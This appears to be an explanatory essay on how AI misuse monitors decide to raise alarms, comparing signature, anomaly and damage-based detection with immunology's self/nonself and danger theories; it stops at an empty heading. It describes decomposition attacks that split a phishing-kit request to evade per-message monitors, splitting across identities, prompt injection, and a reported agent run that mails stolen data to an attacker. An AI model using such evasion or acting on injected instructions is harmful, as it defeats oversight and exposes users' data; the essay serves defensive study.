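# Monitoring AI conversations for misuse: signatures, deviations from normal use, and the damage signals of immunology's danger theory

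## What a misuse monitor decides, and three grounds for an alarm

A misuse monitor is a system, separate from the AI model, that reads the model's traffic and flags, blocks or escalates suspected misuse, such as attempts to use the model for fraud, hacking or violence. It can raise an alarm because the traffic matches a known attack, because it departs from normal use, or because harm appears to be under way.

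Immunologists have argued over a similar choice since the 1990s. The older view is that the immune system attacks whatever is foreign to the body. Polly Matzinger proposed instead, in her danger model, that it responds to alarm signals from injured tissue. Computer scientists borrowed both ideas to build software that detects intruders on computers and networks. The comparison is relevant to AI because some of the hardest misuse to catch consists of many small steps that each look harmless.

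### What a monitor reads, and what can follow a flag

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a monitor is a second safeguard in case that training fails. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call the training brittle because people have found many ways to get harmful content from models that have been through it. The monitor reads users' prompts, uploaded files and the model's replies. Many models now also work as agents, which call tools such as a web browser or an email program, read the results, and repeat in a loop. The monitor then reads the tool calls and their results too. The ordered record of a whole conversation or agent run is called its trajectory.

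Usually the model's developer runs the monitor. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic monitors conversations with its Claude models as they happen, using a group of classifiers that are themselves versions of Claude and each look for one type of violation. A cloud company that hosts someone else's model may run a monitor too. Microsoft scores the traffic of customers who use OpenAI's models through its Azure service. It emails a customer whose score stays high, normally gives them a chance to explain, and suspends them in bad cases. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces an arrangement in which Anthropic's automated systems send flags to the business customer, whose own staff review them.

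Responses to a flag range from mild to severe. At the mild end, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's next reply, or stop the reply. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI described human reviewers who look at the flagged item, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag or ban the user, and where they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 of the bans. Sending the police to an innocent user's door does far more harm than adding a line of hidden instructions to their conversation, so a sensible operator demands more evidence before calling the police.

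### Match, departure, damage

The oldest ground for an alarm is a match with something known to be bad. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* defines a signature as a pattern that corresponds to a known threat. One of its examples is an email attachment called "freepics.exe", which identifies a known piece of malware. An attacker can evade that signature by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". AI companies use the same technique to detect images of child sexual abuse. Software computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each uploaded image and looks it up in a database of hashes of known images. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images nobody has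 yet confirmed or hashed.

A classifier like that one counts as signature detection in a broad sense, since it generalises from examples and does not need an exact copy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described signature detection as deciding in advance what type of behaviour is undesirable. A classifier that has learned from forbidden content, or that applies a written policy, fits that description.

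An anomaly detector builds a profile of ordinary behaviour and flags whatever departs from it. Because it needs no knowledge of the attack, it can catch one that nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless activity that is new. NIST's *Guide* gives the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run while the software was learning, it will look like an attack when it does. A patient attacker can also increase bad activity so slowly that a profile which keeps updating itself includes it as normal. Anthropic's investigators use this ground for an alarm when they compare a spike in an account's activity with typical usage.

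In computer security, "signature" means only a description of a known attack. An anomaly detector stores patterns of benign use, which are not signatures, and flags departures from them. Some security writers call signature matching "misuse detection", but NIST avoids that phrase because it suggests that signatures are the only way to detect misuse.

A damage signal is evidence that someone is doing harm, or has assembled the means to do it, whether or not the activity looks unusual. NIST has no separate class for damage signals, but one of its sample signatures, a log entry showing that a computer's security logging has been switched off, comes close. The entry would look the same whatever method the attacker had used. An engineer can therefore write down a damage signal and match it like any other pattern, but it describes the result of an attack rather than its method.

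Pramod and colleagues argue that monitors of AI agents should look for harm in the agent's own actions, because an attacker's message does nothing until the agent acts on it. In one of their transcripts, the agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt the run before anything had happened, while one at message 71 would be too late to keep the data from the attacker. This is a recurring problem with using damage as the ground for an alarm, because the best evidence tends to arrive when little harm can still be prevented.

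### One attack under each ground

Suppose someone wants a phishing kit, which consists of a counterfeit login page, an email that lures people to it, and a way to collect the passwords they type. An AI model may well refuse a plain request for the kit. So the attacker asks for the parts one at a time and describes each innocently, for example as a page for a site migration or a routine password reminder. This is a decomposition attack, which Pramod and colleagues define as a harmful goal *h* that the user splits into requests *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, such that all the requests together achieve *h* but no single one does. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) used a phishing kit to test monitoring across sessions.

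| Ground for the alarm | In a single request | In the account's whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Match with known bad | Nothing, unless the text copies a phishing template already on file | A match, if someone has written down which parts make up a kit |
| Departure from normal use | Nothing: web developers ask for login pages and reminder emails every day | Perhaps an odd mixture of requests, or a burst of outgoing email |
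| Damage | Very little: a form that saves what visitors type has honest uses | Every part of a working kit in the same hands; in an agent run, perhaps strangers' passwords in the tool results |

The middle column is nearly empty, which is why decomposition gets past a monitor that reads one message at a time. The right-hand column looks more useful, but it doesn't prove misuse, because a company that sends its own staff mock phishing emails as training assembles the same parts. In an ordinary chat, the monitor can see the means of theft but not the theft, because the user copies the pieces out and combines them elsewhere.

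In a prompt injection, the user is innocent. The attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as though the user had given them. A signature might match the wording of a known injection, while an anomaly detector might flag a tool call unrelated to the user's task. The damage signal would be the user's private data being sent to an unfamiliar address.

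### How much history the monitor reads

The ground for an alarm and the context a monitor uses are separate choices, but people sometimes conflate them by contrasting "context-based" with "signature-based" monitoring. The context is the history that the monitor reads around the item it evaluates. It can be as narrow as a single message, or it can include the conversation, the agent run with all its tool results, or everything an account has done over days or weeks. Some monitors also link several accounts.

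As the table suggests, any ground can be combined with any amount of history. The confusion between the two probably comes from older software. According to NIST's *Guide*, signature matching could not remember earlier requests, so it missed attacks made up of several events when no single event clearly indicated an attack. That was a limit of tools that compared one string of characters with a list. The same guide describes software that tracked history and used it to detect departures from proper use. In a file-transfer session, for instance, most commands are suspicious before the user has logged in and innocent afterwards. A wide context is not in itself a damage signal either, since a monitor could read a month of someone's conversations and search them only for known phrases.

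Somebody has to store the history, and this has caused friction between AI companies and their business customers. Many of these customers want zero data retention, which means the AI company keeps no prompts or replies after processing them. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its existing checks for such customers judge each interaction individually, and previewed a system that looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays encrypted or on the customer's own machines. Anthropic at first required 30 days of retention for its Claude Fable 5 model, then designed a version in which the customer holds the data and Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of it. Both companies' reason is that serious misuse may show up only across several sessions or accounts.

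More history can also make a monitor worse. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) describes how an attack can pass when the attacker splits it across separate histories, while a defender who merges unrelated innocent requests can mistake them for an attack and block them. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the defender groups requests. If honest requests keep coming from recognisable groups and attacks come from new ones, the defender can tell them apart while blocking few honest requests. If honest requests also come from new groups that look just like the attacker's, stronger protection necessarily blocks more of them.

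### Why most alarms can be false

Three quantities describe how well a monitor performs. Recall is the share of misuse that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent traffic that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and this is the number that matters to whoever has to act on them. Precision depends on the other two and on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is misuse:

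$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

Here *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate.

If a monitor with 90% recall screens one million conversations, of which 100 are misuse, it flags 90 of the 100. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 innocent conversations, so its precision is 90 out of roughly 10,090, or just under 0.9%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.05% reduces the false alarms to about 500 and raises precision to about 15%. For half of the alarms to be right, the monitor could flag only about one innocent conversation in 11,000. Better recall barely helps, because a monitor that caught all 100 cases at a 1% false-positive rate would still have a precision of only about 1%.

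Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection. He imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With 70% recall and the same false-positive rate, 58% would still be genuine. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's performance depends far more on its ability to suppress false alarms than on its ability to recognise attacks. He took studies of operators in power stations and factories to suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

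Axelsson also compared published results with this requirement. The anomaly detectors produced at least ten times too many false alarms, though this finding came from a single study. The best signature-based detector came close to the target, but on simulated traffic. Those systems are out of date and the intrusion rate was a guess, but the formula applies to any detector, including one built on a modern language model. Pramod and colleagues report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%, which is a reasonable way to compare monitors, but in the example above, a rate of 10% would produce about 100,000 false alarms alongside 90 correct ones.

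A second review can raise precision. Suppose the 10,090 conversations flagged by the first monitor go to a second reader, human or machine, who also has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If the second reader's mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, 81 true cases and about 100 false ones remain. Precision rises to about 45%, but nine more true cases are missed. In practice, the two will probably misjudge some of the same conversations, so the gain will be smaller. Microsoft follows this pattern, using automated review first and human reviewers for the doubtful cases.

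The base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and enforcement figures do not give the real rate. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans include accounts that broke its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, and they are a count of accounts, not a share of conversations. The rate also depends on what is counted as one item of misuse. A phishing kit built over twenty conversations could count as twenty items, as one, or as none if the monitor judges each conversation alone. Axelsson raised the same difficulty about computer logs, asking how much data a detector must examine before anyone can say that it has missed an attack.

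### Five terms from immunology

An immune system also has to find rare invaders in a mass of harmless material, most of it the body's own. An antigen is any molecule, or part of one, that immune cells can recognise. Bacteria, viruses and healthy tissues all carry antigens. Each T cell, a type of white blood cell, has receptors for a narrow range of antigens. When a T cell responds, it may kill infected cells or direct other immune cells to act.

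Most T cells recognise an antigen only when another cell displays a fragment of it on its own surface. Antigen-presenting cells specialise in this, and they also help determine whether the T cell responds. The best known are dendritic cells, which collect material in the tissues and carry it to the lymph nodes, where T cells gather.

Tolerance is the absence of an immune response to a particular antigen, especially one of the body's own. When tolerance fails, immune cells attack healthy tissue, which is called autoimmunity. In type 1 diabetes, for example, they destroy the cells that make insulin. The closest equivalent to autoimmunity in a misuse monitor is a false positive that leads to a ban.

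## The immune system as a detector of foreign matter

In the early 1900s the German physician Paul Ehrlich used the term "horror autotoxicus" for the immune system's worst kind of false positive, an attack on the body's own tissues. He held that a healthy body must have some way of avoiding it. The self/nonself model explains how by proposing that the immune system tolerates the body's own molecules and attacks foreign ones. *Self or nonself* (Duhamel and Salzet, 2025) places the model's heyday between 1950 and the early 1980s. Of the three grounds for an alarm, the model uses departure from normal, where "normal" means the molecules that belong to one particular body.

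### Tolerance acquired early in life

The model owes a lot to a finding in cattle that the American biologist Ray Owen made in 1945. Twin calves usually share a blood supply in the womb, and Owen found that most of them are born with a mixture of each other's red blood cells. Fraternal twins are genetically foreign to each other, yet neither twin attacks the other's cells. In 1949 the Australian scientists Frank Macfarlane Burnet and Frank Fenner predicted from such cases that if foreign cells became established in an embryo, the animal would later make no antibodies against them. The Nobel Prize's *Immune tolerance* (2025) quotes this prediction. (Antibodies are proteins that bind to an antigen and help to destroy whatever carries it.) On this view the immune system tolerates whatever it meets early enough, and no inborn label marks a molecule as the body's own.

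The British zoologist Peter Medawar came to the same question through skin grafts. Animal-breeding researchers had asked him how to tell identical twin cattle from fraternal ones. He expected fraternal twins to reject each other's skin, but nearly all accepted it, though they rejected skin from unrelated animals.

With Rupert Billingham and Leslie Brent, Medawar then tried to produce this tolerance on purpose. The team used inbred mice, which are so alike genetically that any mouse can stand in for another of its strain as a donor. *Immunological Tolerance* (Medawar, 1960) describes the basic experiment. An adult mouse of strain A destroys injected cells from strain CBA, and afterwards it rejects CBA skin faster than usual. The team instead injected CBA cells into strain A mice shortly before or after birth. When these mice grew up, many accepted CBA skin as if it were their own, but they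 rejected skin from a third strain.

The first report, in 1953, covered only a small number of mice, and the team published a much fuller study in 1956. *Medawar's legacy to cellular immunology and clinical transplantation* (Simpson, 2015) also describes separate work on newborn mice, in which injections made the mice tolerant only during their first few days. Injections given slightly later had no effect, and even later injections made the mice reject grafts more quickly.

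The tolerant mice accepted the grafts because their own immune response had changed, rather than because the grafts had lost their foreign antigens. The team showed this by giving tolerant mice white blood cells from ordinary strain A mice. The tolerant mice then slowly rejected skin that they had accepted until then. Cells from strain A mice that had already rejected CBA tissue destroyed the grafts within a week.

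Later researchers have reproduced the effect many times, though not reliably. According to *Immunological Consequences of In Utero Exposure to Foreign Antigens*, exposure before birth has never produced tolerance in most subjects.

### Random receptors and a purge

Medawar's experiments showed that an animal can acquire tolerance, but not how. Burnet supplied a mechanism, beginning in 1957 with a theory he named clonal selection. According to the theory, each lymphocyte (the type of white blood cell that includes T cells and antibody-making B cells) carries its own pattern of receptor before it has met any antigen. When an antigen happens to fit, that cell multiplies. Burnet pointed out, in a passage reproduced on the teaching site Immunopaedia, that this also explains immune memory, because more matching cells are in circulation when the same antigen returns, so the second response is larger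 and faster. Janeway (1989), in *Approaching the Asymptote*, recalled that clonal selection had become the central paradigm of immunology by 1967.

If the patterns are random, some of them will fit the body's own molecules. Burnet (1960), in *Immunological recognition of self*, used an analogy to explain how the body removes them. A computer produces ten million random four-letter combinations, a team of English speakers strikes out every English word, and the computer stores the rest. Anything that later matches the stored list is not English. In the body, contact with its own molecules before birth removes the patterns that fit them. This procedure is called negative selection, and programmers later copied it to build anomaly detectors.

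Burnet had considered three designs. The body could store patterns for everything it does not contain, for everything it does contain, or for both, stored separately. He chose the first because it gives positive recognition of whatever needs attacking. The anomaly detectors in NIST's *Guide* are closer to the second, because they store profiles of ordinary activity. Each cell in Burnet's design works by matching, much as a signature does, but the body need not have met the germ before, because the stored patterns cover, in principle, everything foreign.

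In 1961 Jacques Miller found that mice without a thymus, an organ in the upper chest, grew up with severe immune deficiency. It took until 1987 and 1988 for two teams, one led by Philippa Marrack and John Kappler and the other by Harald von Boehmer, to show that self-reactive T cells die there. The Nobel Prize background paper and Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Immune Tolerance Regulation Is Critical to Immune Homeostasis*, describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

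1. Immature T cells travel from the bone marrow to the thymus. Each assembles its receptor from randomly combined gene segments, which could in theory produce more than 10¹⁵ different receptors.
2. Cells in the thymus display fragments of the body's own proteins, held in molecules called MHC. A T cell whose receptor cannot engage this combination dies. It would be useless, because T cells elsewhere in the body have to read antigens in the same holders.
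3. The survivors meet a wider selection of the body's own fragments. A gene called *AIRE* switches on the production, inside the thymus, of proteins that otherwise occur only in particular organs. T cells that bind strongly to any of these fragments die.
4. The remaining T cells leave the thymus and circulate.

People with a faulty *AIRE* gene develop autoimmune disease in several hormone-producing glands, which is strong evidence that the third step matters.

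The purge can only be as good as the sample of the body that the thymus displays. Bretscher (2014) notes in *The Activation and Inactivation of Mature CD4 T cells* that a low level of insulin in the thymus goes with a higher risk of autoimmune diabetes. Similarly, NIST's monthly maintenance job looks like an attack if it was missing from the training sample.

### The second signal

A T cell that has left the thymus may still match one of the body's own molecules, and it would be dangerous if a match alone could start an attack. In 1970 Peter Bretscher and Melvin Cohn proposed that activating a lymphocyte takes two signals, the first from the antigen that fits its receptor and the second from a helper lymphocyte that has recognised the same antigen. A lymphocyte switches off if it receives the first signal for long enough without the second.

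This rule can separate self from foreign without any label on the antigen, because it detects molecules that arrive late. The body's own molecules are always present, so each new lymphocyte that matches one meets it at once, has no helper and switches off. Matching cells therefore never build up. A foreign molecule is absent at first, so the cells that match it can accumulate, and by the time it arrives there are enough of them to help one another.

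Bretscher supports the idea with experiments on rabbits from the early 1960s. Researchers gave newborn rabbits a large dose of a cow blood protein, and at three months the rabbits made no antibodies against it. When injected with the human version instead, the rabbits did make antibodies. Some of these also bound the cow protein, so cells able to recognise it had survived. (Normally, about 15% of rabbits' antibodies against the human protein bind the cow one.) Bretscher and Cohn propose that too few cells matched the cow protein for any of them to find help, whereas the human protein brought in many more helpers.

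The same mechanism could explain how an infection sometimes sets off an autoimmune disease. Rheumatic heart disease can follow a streptococcal infection, because some of the bacteria's antigens resemble those of heart tissue. Helpers that recognise the bacteria may activate cells that also attack the heart.

In the mid-1970s Kevin Lafferty and Alastair Cunningham proposed a different second signal. They mixed lymphocytes with cells from genetically different animals and measured how strongly the lymphocytes responded. The foreign cells had to carry plenty of foreign MHC molecules to provoke a good response, but some that did were still poor stimulators, so the good ones had to have some additional property. By the late 1980s immunologists had identified the good stimulators as antigen-presenting cells, which carry what are now called costimulatory molecules. These molecules engage a second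 receptor on the T cell. In 1987 Marc Jenkins and Ronald Schwartz showed that a T cell becomes unresponsive if it binds its antigen without costimulation.

In Bretscher and Cohn's scheme, the second signal depends on the antigen, because a second lymphocyte must also recognise it. This resembles requiring a second reviewer to agree before anyone acts on a flag. In Lafferty and Cunningham's model, the second signal comes from a presenting cell that doesn't itself distinguish foreign antigens from the body's own. The model explained why some presenting cells activate T cells, but not what prevents them from activating T cells against the body's own antigens.

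### Janeway's library of microbial signatures

The American immunologist Charles Janeway offered an answer in 1989. He started from the fact that immunologists usually had to mix a harmless foreign protein with an adjuvant, a booster that often contained bits of dead microbes, to get a good response to it. He called this "the immunologists' dirty little secret". If foreignness were enough to trigger a response, the protein should have worked without the adjuvant.

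Janeway proposed that antigen-presenting cells carry inherited receptors for molecular patterns that large groups of microbes share and that the body's own cells lack. When these receptors detect such a pattern, the cell displays costimulatory molecules, and a T cell that recognises the accompanying antigen can respond. Without the pattern, the T cell gets only the first signal, the antigen. In Janeway's model, the immune system therefore distinguishes infectious from non-infectious material and does not treat everything foreign as a threat.

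The presenting cell holds what a monitor would call a library of signatures, which evolved over many generations and which each animal inherits instead of learning. This library is harder to evade than a list of file names. An attacker can easily rename "freepics.exe", but *The Toll Road*, from the US National Association of Science Writers, explains that the microbial molecules serving as signatures have to be important to the microbe, because otherwise microbes would long ago have evolved to do without them. One example is lipopolysaccharide, a component of the outer membrane of many bacteria.

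Biologists later found the receptors Janeway had predicted. Jules Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how the *Toll* gene helps fruit flies fight infection, and other researchers found related Toll-like receptors in mammals. By 2009, researchers had discovered several families of pattern-recognition receptors (Medzhitov, 2009, *Approaching the Asymptote: 20 Years Later*). These discoveries confirmed that the signatures exist and help start immune responses, but not that every response needs one.

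Transplants suggest that some immune responses don't depend on recognizing microbial signatures. Mice reject grafts from other strains even though, as Bretscher points out, the grafted tissue presumably carries no microbial patterns. Polly Matzinger's danger model explains such rejection by treating injured tissue as the trigger.

### Suppression of the cells that escape

Costimulation reduces the risk from self-reactive T cells but doesn't remove it, since an infection could supply the second signal while such a cell was nearby. In the 1970s many immunologists believed that "suppressor" T cells kept other T cells in check. Researchers had attributed important features of these suppressor cells to a particular stretch of DNA, and the field collapsed after gene sequencing in the 1980s showed that this stretch did not exist.

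One puzzling result from 1969 survived. Yasuaki Nishizuka and Teruyo Sakakura had removed the thymus from mice three days after birth, and the mice developed autoimmune diseases, even though losing the source of T cells should have weakened their immune systems. Shimon Sakaguchi, who later joined Nishizuka's laboratory, suspected that the timing explained the disease. Karolinska Institutet (2025) summarises his hypothesis that the thymus produces self-reactive T cells from the start but begins to produce the cells that restrain them only on about day three. On this account, enough of the restraining cells have left the thymus by day seven that removing it no longer causes disease.

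Sakaguchi identified regulatory T cells in 1995. His team took T cells from healthy mice, removed those that carried a surface protein called CD25, and injected the rest into mice without a thymus. The recipients developed inflammation of the thyroid, the stomach, the joints and other organs. Recipients that also received the CD25 cells soon enough stayed healthy. The experiment showed that a healthy mouse carries T cells capable of attacking its own organs, and that regulatory T cells, which carry CD25, prevent them from doing so.

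Many researchers remained sceptical, partly because ordinary T cells can also carry CD25 when active. A clearer marker came from a strain of sickly mice that first appeared in a US radiation laboratory in the 1940s. Males with the mutation died within weeks as their own T cells destroyed their tissues. The Nobel Prize's *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025) describes how Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell narrowed the search to 20 genes and found the fault in the last one they examined, which they named *Foxp3*. Adding a working copy protected the mice, and in 2001 Brunkow and Ramsdell showed that faults in the human version cause IPEX, an autoimmune disease that kills young boys unless they receive a stem cell transplant. Two years later Sakaguchi's team showed that inserting *Foxp3* turns ordinary T cells into regulatory ones. Brunkow, Ramsdell and Sakaguchi shared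 the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

Regulatory T cells suppress other T cells by releasing inhibitory substances and taking up a growth factor that those cells need. Deletion in the thymus removes faulty detectors before they go into service. Regulatory T cells stop the alarms of those that remain from leading to an attack. Mice and boys without *Foxp3* become fatally ill even though their thymus still deletes self-reactive cells, so deletion alone does not keep the false-positive rate low enough for survival.

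### What the model explains, and the cases that trouble it

The self/nonself model works best for transplants. It explains why people reject organs from strangers but not from an identical twin, why a second graft from the same donor fails faster than the first, and why surgeons match the MHC types of donors and recipients. It also explains how the body can respond to a virus that no human has encountered before. Duhamel and Salzet criticize the model as a general theory but still consider a rough division into self and nonself directly relevant to transplant rejection and the prevention of autoimmunity.

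Harmless foreign matter is harder for the model to explain. The gut holds a huge population of bacteria, and many of them carry the patterns that should trigger Janeway's receptors, yet a healthy immune system mostly does not attack them. Food is foreign too, and Medawar already knew of experiments in which guinea pigs that had eaten a chemical did not develop the usual allergic reaction when researchers later put it on their skin. Defenders of the model can reply that the body acquires tolerance and can come to tolerate more things over time. Regulatory T cells and certain antigen-presenting cells contribute to tolerance of gut bacteria, although researchers are still working out how.

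Burnet had argued similarly in 1960 that Medawar's experiments had simply enlarged the "self" of the mice. But if "self" means whatever the immune system tolerates, no tolerated bacterium could count as evidence against the model. Burnet and Fenner's original version avoids this problem by specifying in advance that the body will tolerate the molecules present early in life. However, people keep encountering new foods and new gut bacteria for decades and mostly tolerate them, so early exposure can't be the whole explanation.

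A fetus inherits half of its genes from its father, so it carries antigens that are foreign to the mother. She would reject a skin graft from the father, but she carries the fetus for months. Medawar's team stated this paradox in 1956. In his Nobel lecture, Medawar emphasised the barrier that keeps most cells from passing between mother and fetus. Some cells still cross it, and small numbers of foreign cells can persist in adults for years. Regulatory T cells are now part of the explanation, and Han and colleagues add that immune cells in the lining of the womb have receptors that inhibit them when they touch the outer cells of the placenta. Each explanation is reasonable but adds a local exception to the rule that the immune system attacks what is foreign.

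Tumours raise the opposite difficulty, since they grow from the body's own cells. Burnet thought that immune recognition might have evolved originally to find mutated cells, whose altered proteins would look foreign, and that defence against germs came later. One explanation for why so many tumours survive is that they can attract large numbers of regulatory T cells, which protect them by suppressing the immune response. James Allison showed that blocking CTLA-4, a molecule that acts as a brake on T cells, can release an attack on a tumour. This supports the idea that restraint is part of the problem, since the T cells could evidently recognise the tumour but were not attacking it.

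Defenders of the model can probably answer autoimmune disease more easily than any other counterexample, although it looks like the plainest one. A detector of foreign matter can still produce false positives. Medawar suggested that autoimmune reactions should arise only against substances that the immune system never normally meets. Later research added faulty deletion, failed suppression and resemblance between a germ and the body's own tissue as explanations. Sakaguchi's experiments do rule out the simplest version of the model, in which a healthy body contains no cells that recognise self, but they leave the weaker claim that a healthy body does not usually attack itself.

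Bretscher defends a stronger claim, that mature T cells still distinguish self from foreign after leaving the thymus. He objects that in Janeway's and Matzinger's models, activation depends on a T cell's surroundings, so a nearby infection or injury could activate a self-reactive helper T cell. Supporters of those models reply that only a few such cells would become active, and that they would switch off once the infection had passed. Bretscher finds this implausible and argues that helper T cells, like other lymphocytes, need help from cells that recognise the same antigen.

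Bretscher's best evidence comes from B cells and killer T cells. Most of these need helper T cells for a sustained response, and antigen can inactivate them when help is missing, though one of the paper's reviewers pointed out that some killer T cell responses begin without helpers. The rule is harder to extend to helper T cells, for two reasons that Bretscher gives. If a helper T cell needs an active helper, something has to activate the first one. And in an animal that has never met the antigen, matching cells are so rare that they would seldom meet. He proposed a revised, two-step version of the model in 1999 partly to deal with these problems, but he acknowledges that most immunologists have followed Janeway and Matzinger instead.

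## The immune system as a detector of damage

In Janeway's model, an antigen-presenting cell gives a T cell a second signal when it detects microbial patterns. Polly Matzinger, an immunologist at the US National Institutes of Health, kept this signal but proposed that injury to the body's own tissue triggers it. In *Tolerance, Danger, and the Extended Family* (1994), she credited the idea to her colleague Ephraim Fuchs, who had spent two years arguing that the immune system does not discriminate between self and nonself.

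*How tissue injury alarms the immune system* (Pugin, 2012) quotes Matzinger, who compared the immune system to the police in a newspaper in 1998. Under the self/nonself model, the police accept everyone they met in elementary school and kill any new migrant. Under the danger model, they accept tourists and immigrants "until they start breaking windows", and they treat foreign and local window-breakers alike.

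The comparison leaves out the model's requirement that a T cell recognise an antigen. Damage signals determine whether a response starts, and the T cells then attack what they recognise.

### Orderly and disorderly cell death

Cells in the skin, gut and blood die constantly in a healthy body, so cell death alone would not be a reliable sign of damage. Most of these cells die by apoptosis, an orderly process in which the cell breaks itself down and scavenger cells swallow the remains before the contents leak out. Cells destroyed by a burn, a cut or a virus often die by necrosis instead, in which the outer membrane breaks and the contents spill into the surrounding tissue. Matzinger proposed that necrosis, unlike apoptosis, activates nearby dendritic cells, which would allow almost any tissue to alert the immune system to damage.

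Matzinger considered two forms the alarm might take. A stressed cell might produce a special molecule, such as one of the heat shock proteins, which cells make in larger amounts when they overheat or become infected, but an invader could block its production. The alarm could also be a molecule that healthy cells always keep inside and that escapes when the membrane breaks. This alarm would be much harder for an invader to suppress, especially if the cell could not live without the molecule. Misuse monitoring involves a similar choice between relying on an AI agent to report a problem and looking for traces that the harm leaves whether or not the agent reports it.

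If injury triggers the immune response, a virus that copies itself without hurting its host cell should not provoke one, and neither should bacteria that live harmlessly in the gut. The model also accounts for Janeway's "dirty little secret", since adjuvants irritate the tissue at the injection site.

### From injured skin to an active T cell

In *The Real Function of the Immune System*, Matzinger traces the process through a viral skin infection. Dendritic cells in the skin are normally inactive. When the virus bursts some skin cells, nearby dendritic cells become active, take up proteins from their surroundings and travel to the closest lymph node. There they display fragments of the proteins together with costimulatory molecules. A T cell that recognises one of the fragments receives both signals, multiplies, and leaves the node to search for infected cells.

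The dendritic cell cannot distinguish the virus's proteins from those of the skin, so it displays both. Some T cells that recognise healthy skin will therefore become active too. Matzinger's model accepts this error and relies on three rules to correct it:

1. A resting T cell that recognises its antigen without receiving the second signal dies.
2. Only antigen-presenting cells can supply the second signal.
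3. An active T cell needs only the antigen to do its work, but after a short time it either dies or returns to rest, where the first rule applies again.

Killer T cells that recognise the virus gather at the infected site. After they return to rest, they are likely to meet another dendritic cell displaying the virus, which reactivates them. Killer T cells that recognise skin spread over the whole body. Each may kill a few skin cells, but after it returns to rest, it will probably next meet its antigen on healthy skin. Skin cells cannot supply the second signal, so the T cell dies. In this way, healthy tissue gradually removes the cells that would attack it.

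The thymus then has less to do than in the self/nonself model, because it only needs to delete T cells that would respond to the body's own antigen-presenting cells in their normal state, including the proteins those cells routinely pick up. Other tissues maintain tolerance to themselves, so they can change without provoking an immune attack. When a breast begins to produce milk, it makes proteins that were absent early in life, but healthy breast cells display them without a second signal, and any T cells that match them die.

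Matzinger admitted that helper T cells did not fit her theory well. They recognise antigens on a type of MHC molecule that most tissues do not normally carry, so healthy tissue can't easily delete the helper cells that recognise it. One suggestion was that the resulting autoimmune disease is too rare for another safeguard to have evolved, because the safeguard would burden everyone to spare a few people. Small organs would be at particular risk, since fewer T cells pass through them and meet their antigens. The insulin-producing tissue of the pancreas, which type 1 diabetes destroys, is very small.

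### The search for alarm molecules

In 1994 Matzinger could only postulate that alarm molecules existed. Five years later, Stefania Gallucci, Martijn Lolkema and Matzinger reported that necrotic mouse cells activated resting dendritic cells, while apoptotic cells did not. Another team found that human dendritic cells respond differently to necrotic and apoptotic tumour cells. *The danger theory* (Pradeu and Cooper, 2012) reviews these experiments and the search for the molecules responsible.

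The main difficulty in identifying damage signals has been contamination. A protein that looks pure may carry traces of bacterial lipopolysaccharide, which activates immune cells through the receptors that Janeway predicted, so an experimenter can easily mistake a microbial signature for a damage signal. Hajime Kono and Kenneth Rock therefore proposed four requirements for an alarm molecule. It should work when highly purified, its effect should not come from microbial contamination, it should work at concentrations found in injured or diseased tissue, and removing it should ideally weaken the response to dead cells. Kono and Rock acknowledged that few candidates met these requirements.

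Heat shock proteins were once the standard example of a damage signal. But Pugin reports that highly purified versions did not provoke inflammation, and other researchers found that some of these proteins calm the immune system. In 2011 Grace Chen and Gabriel Nuñez conceded that the evidence for heat shock proteins as damage signals was "weak at best".

HMGB1, a protein from the cell nucleus, looked promising as a damage signal because necrotic cells release it and apoptotic ones do not. Antibodies against it prevented late deaths in mice with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But Pugin concludes that most or all of its inflammatory effect comes from bacterial material stuck to it.

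The evidence for uric acid is better. Yan Shi and colleagues found that injured cells release it, that it causes dendritic cells to mature, and that injecting it with an antigen strengthens the killer T cell response. When they eliminated uric acid from mice, the killer T cell response to an antigen on transplanted cells was weaker, which is the kind of evidence needed for the fourth requirement. Uric acid crystals cause the inflammation in gout, though Pugin knew of no evidence that they cause inflammation throughout the body.

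ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, also escapes when the membrane breaks. It helps immune cells release interleukin-1β, a protein that promotes inflammation. But something else must first prompt the cells to make an inactive form of that protein, so Pugin regards ATP as an amplifier.

Pugin's preferred candidates come from mitochondria, which produce most of a cell's energy. They descend from bacteria and still contain bacteria-like DNA. Researchers have found this DNA in the blood of patients with multiple injuries, and injecting mitochondrial material into animals damages their lungs. The DNA activates Toll-like receptor 9, which also detects bacterial DNA. If Pugin is right, one of the body's best damage signals works because it resembles a microbial signature, and Janeway's trigger and Matzinger's are less biologically distinct than their theories suggest.

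### Predictions that differ

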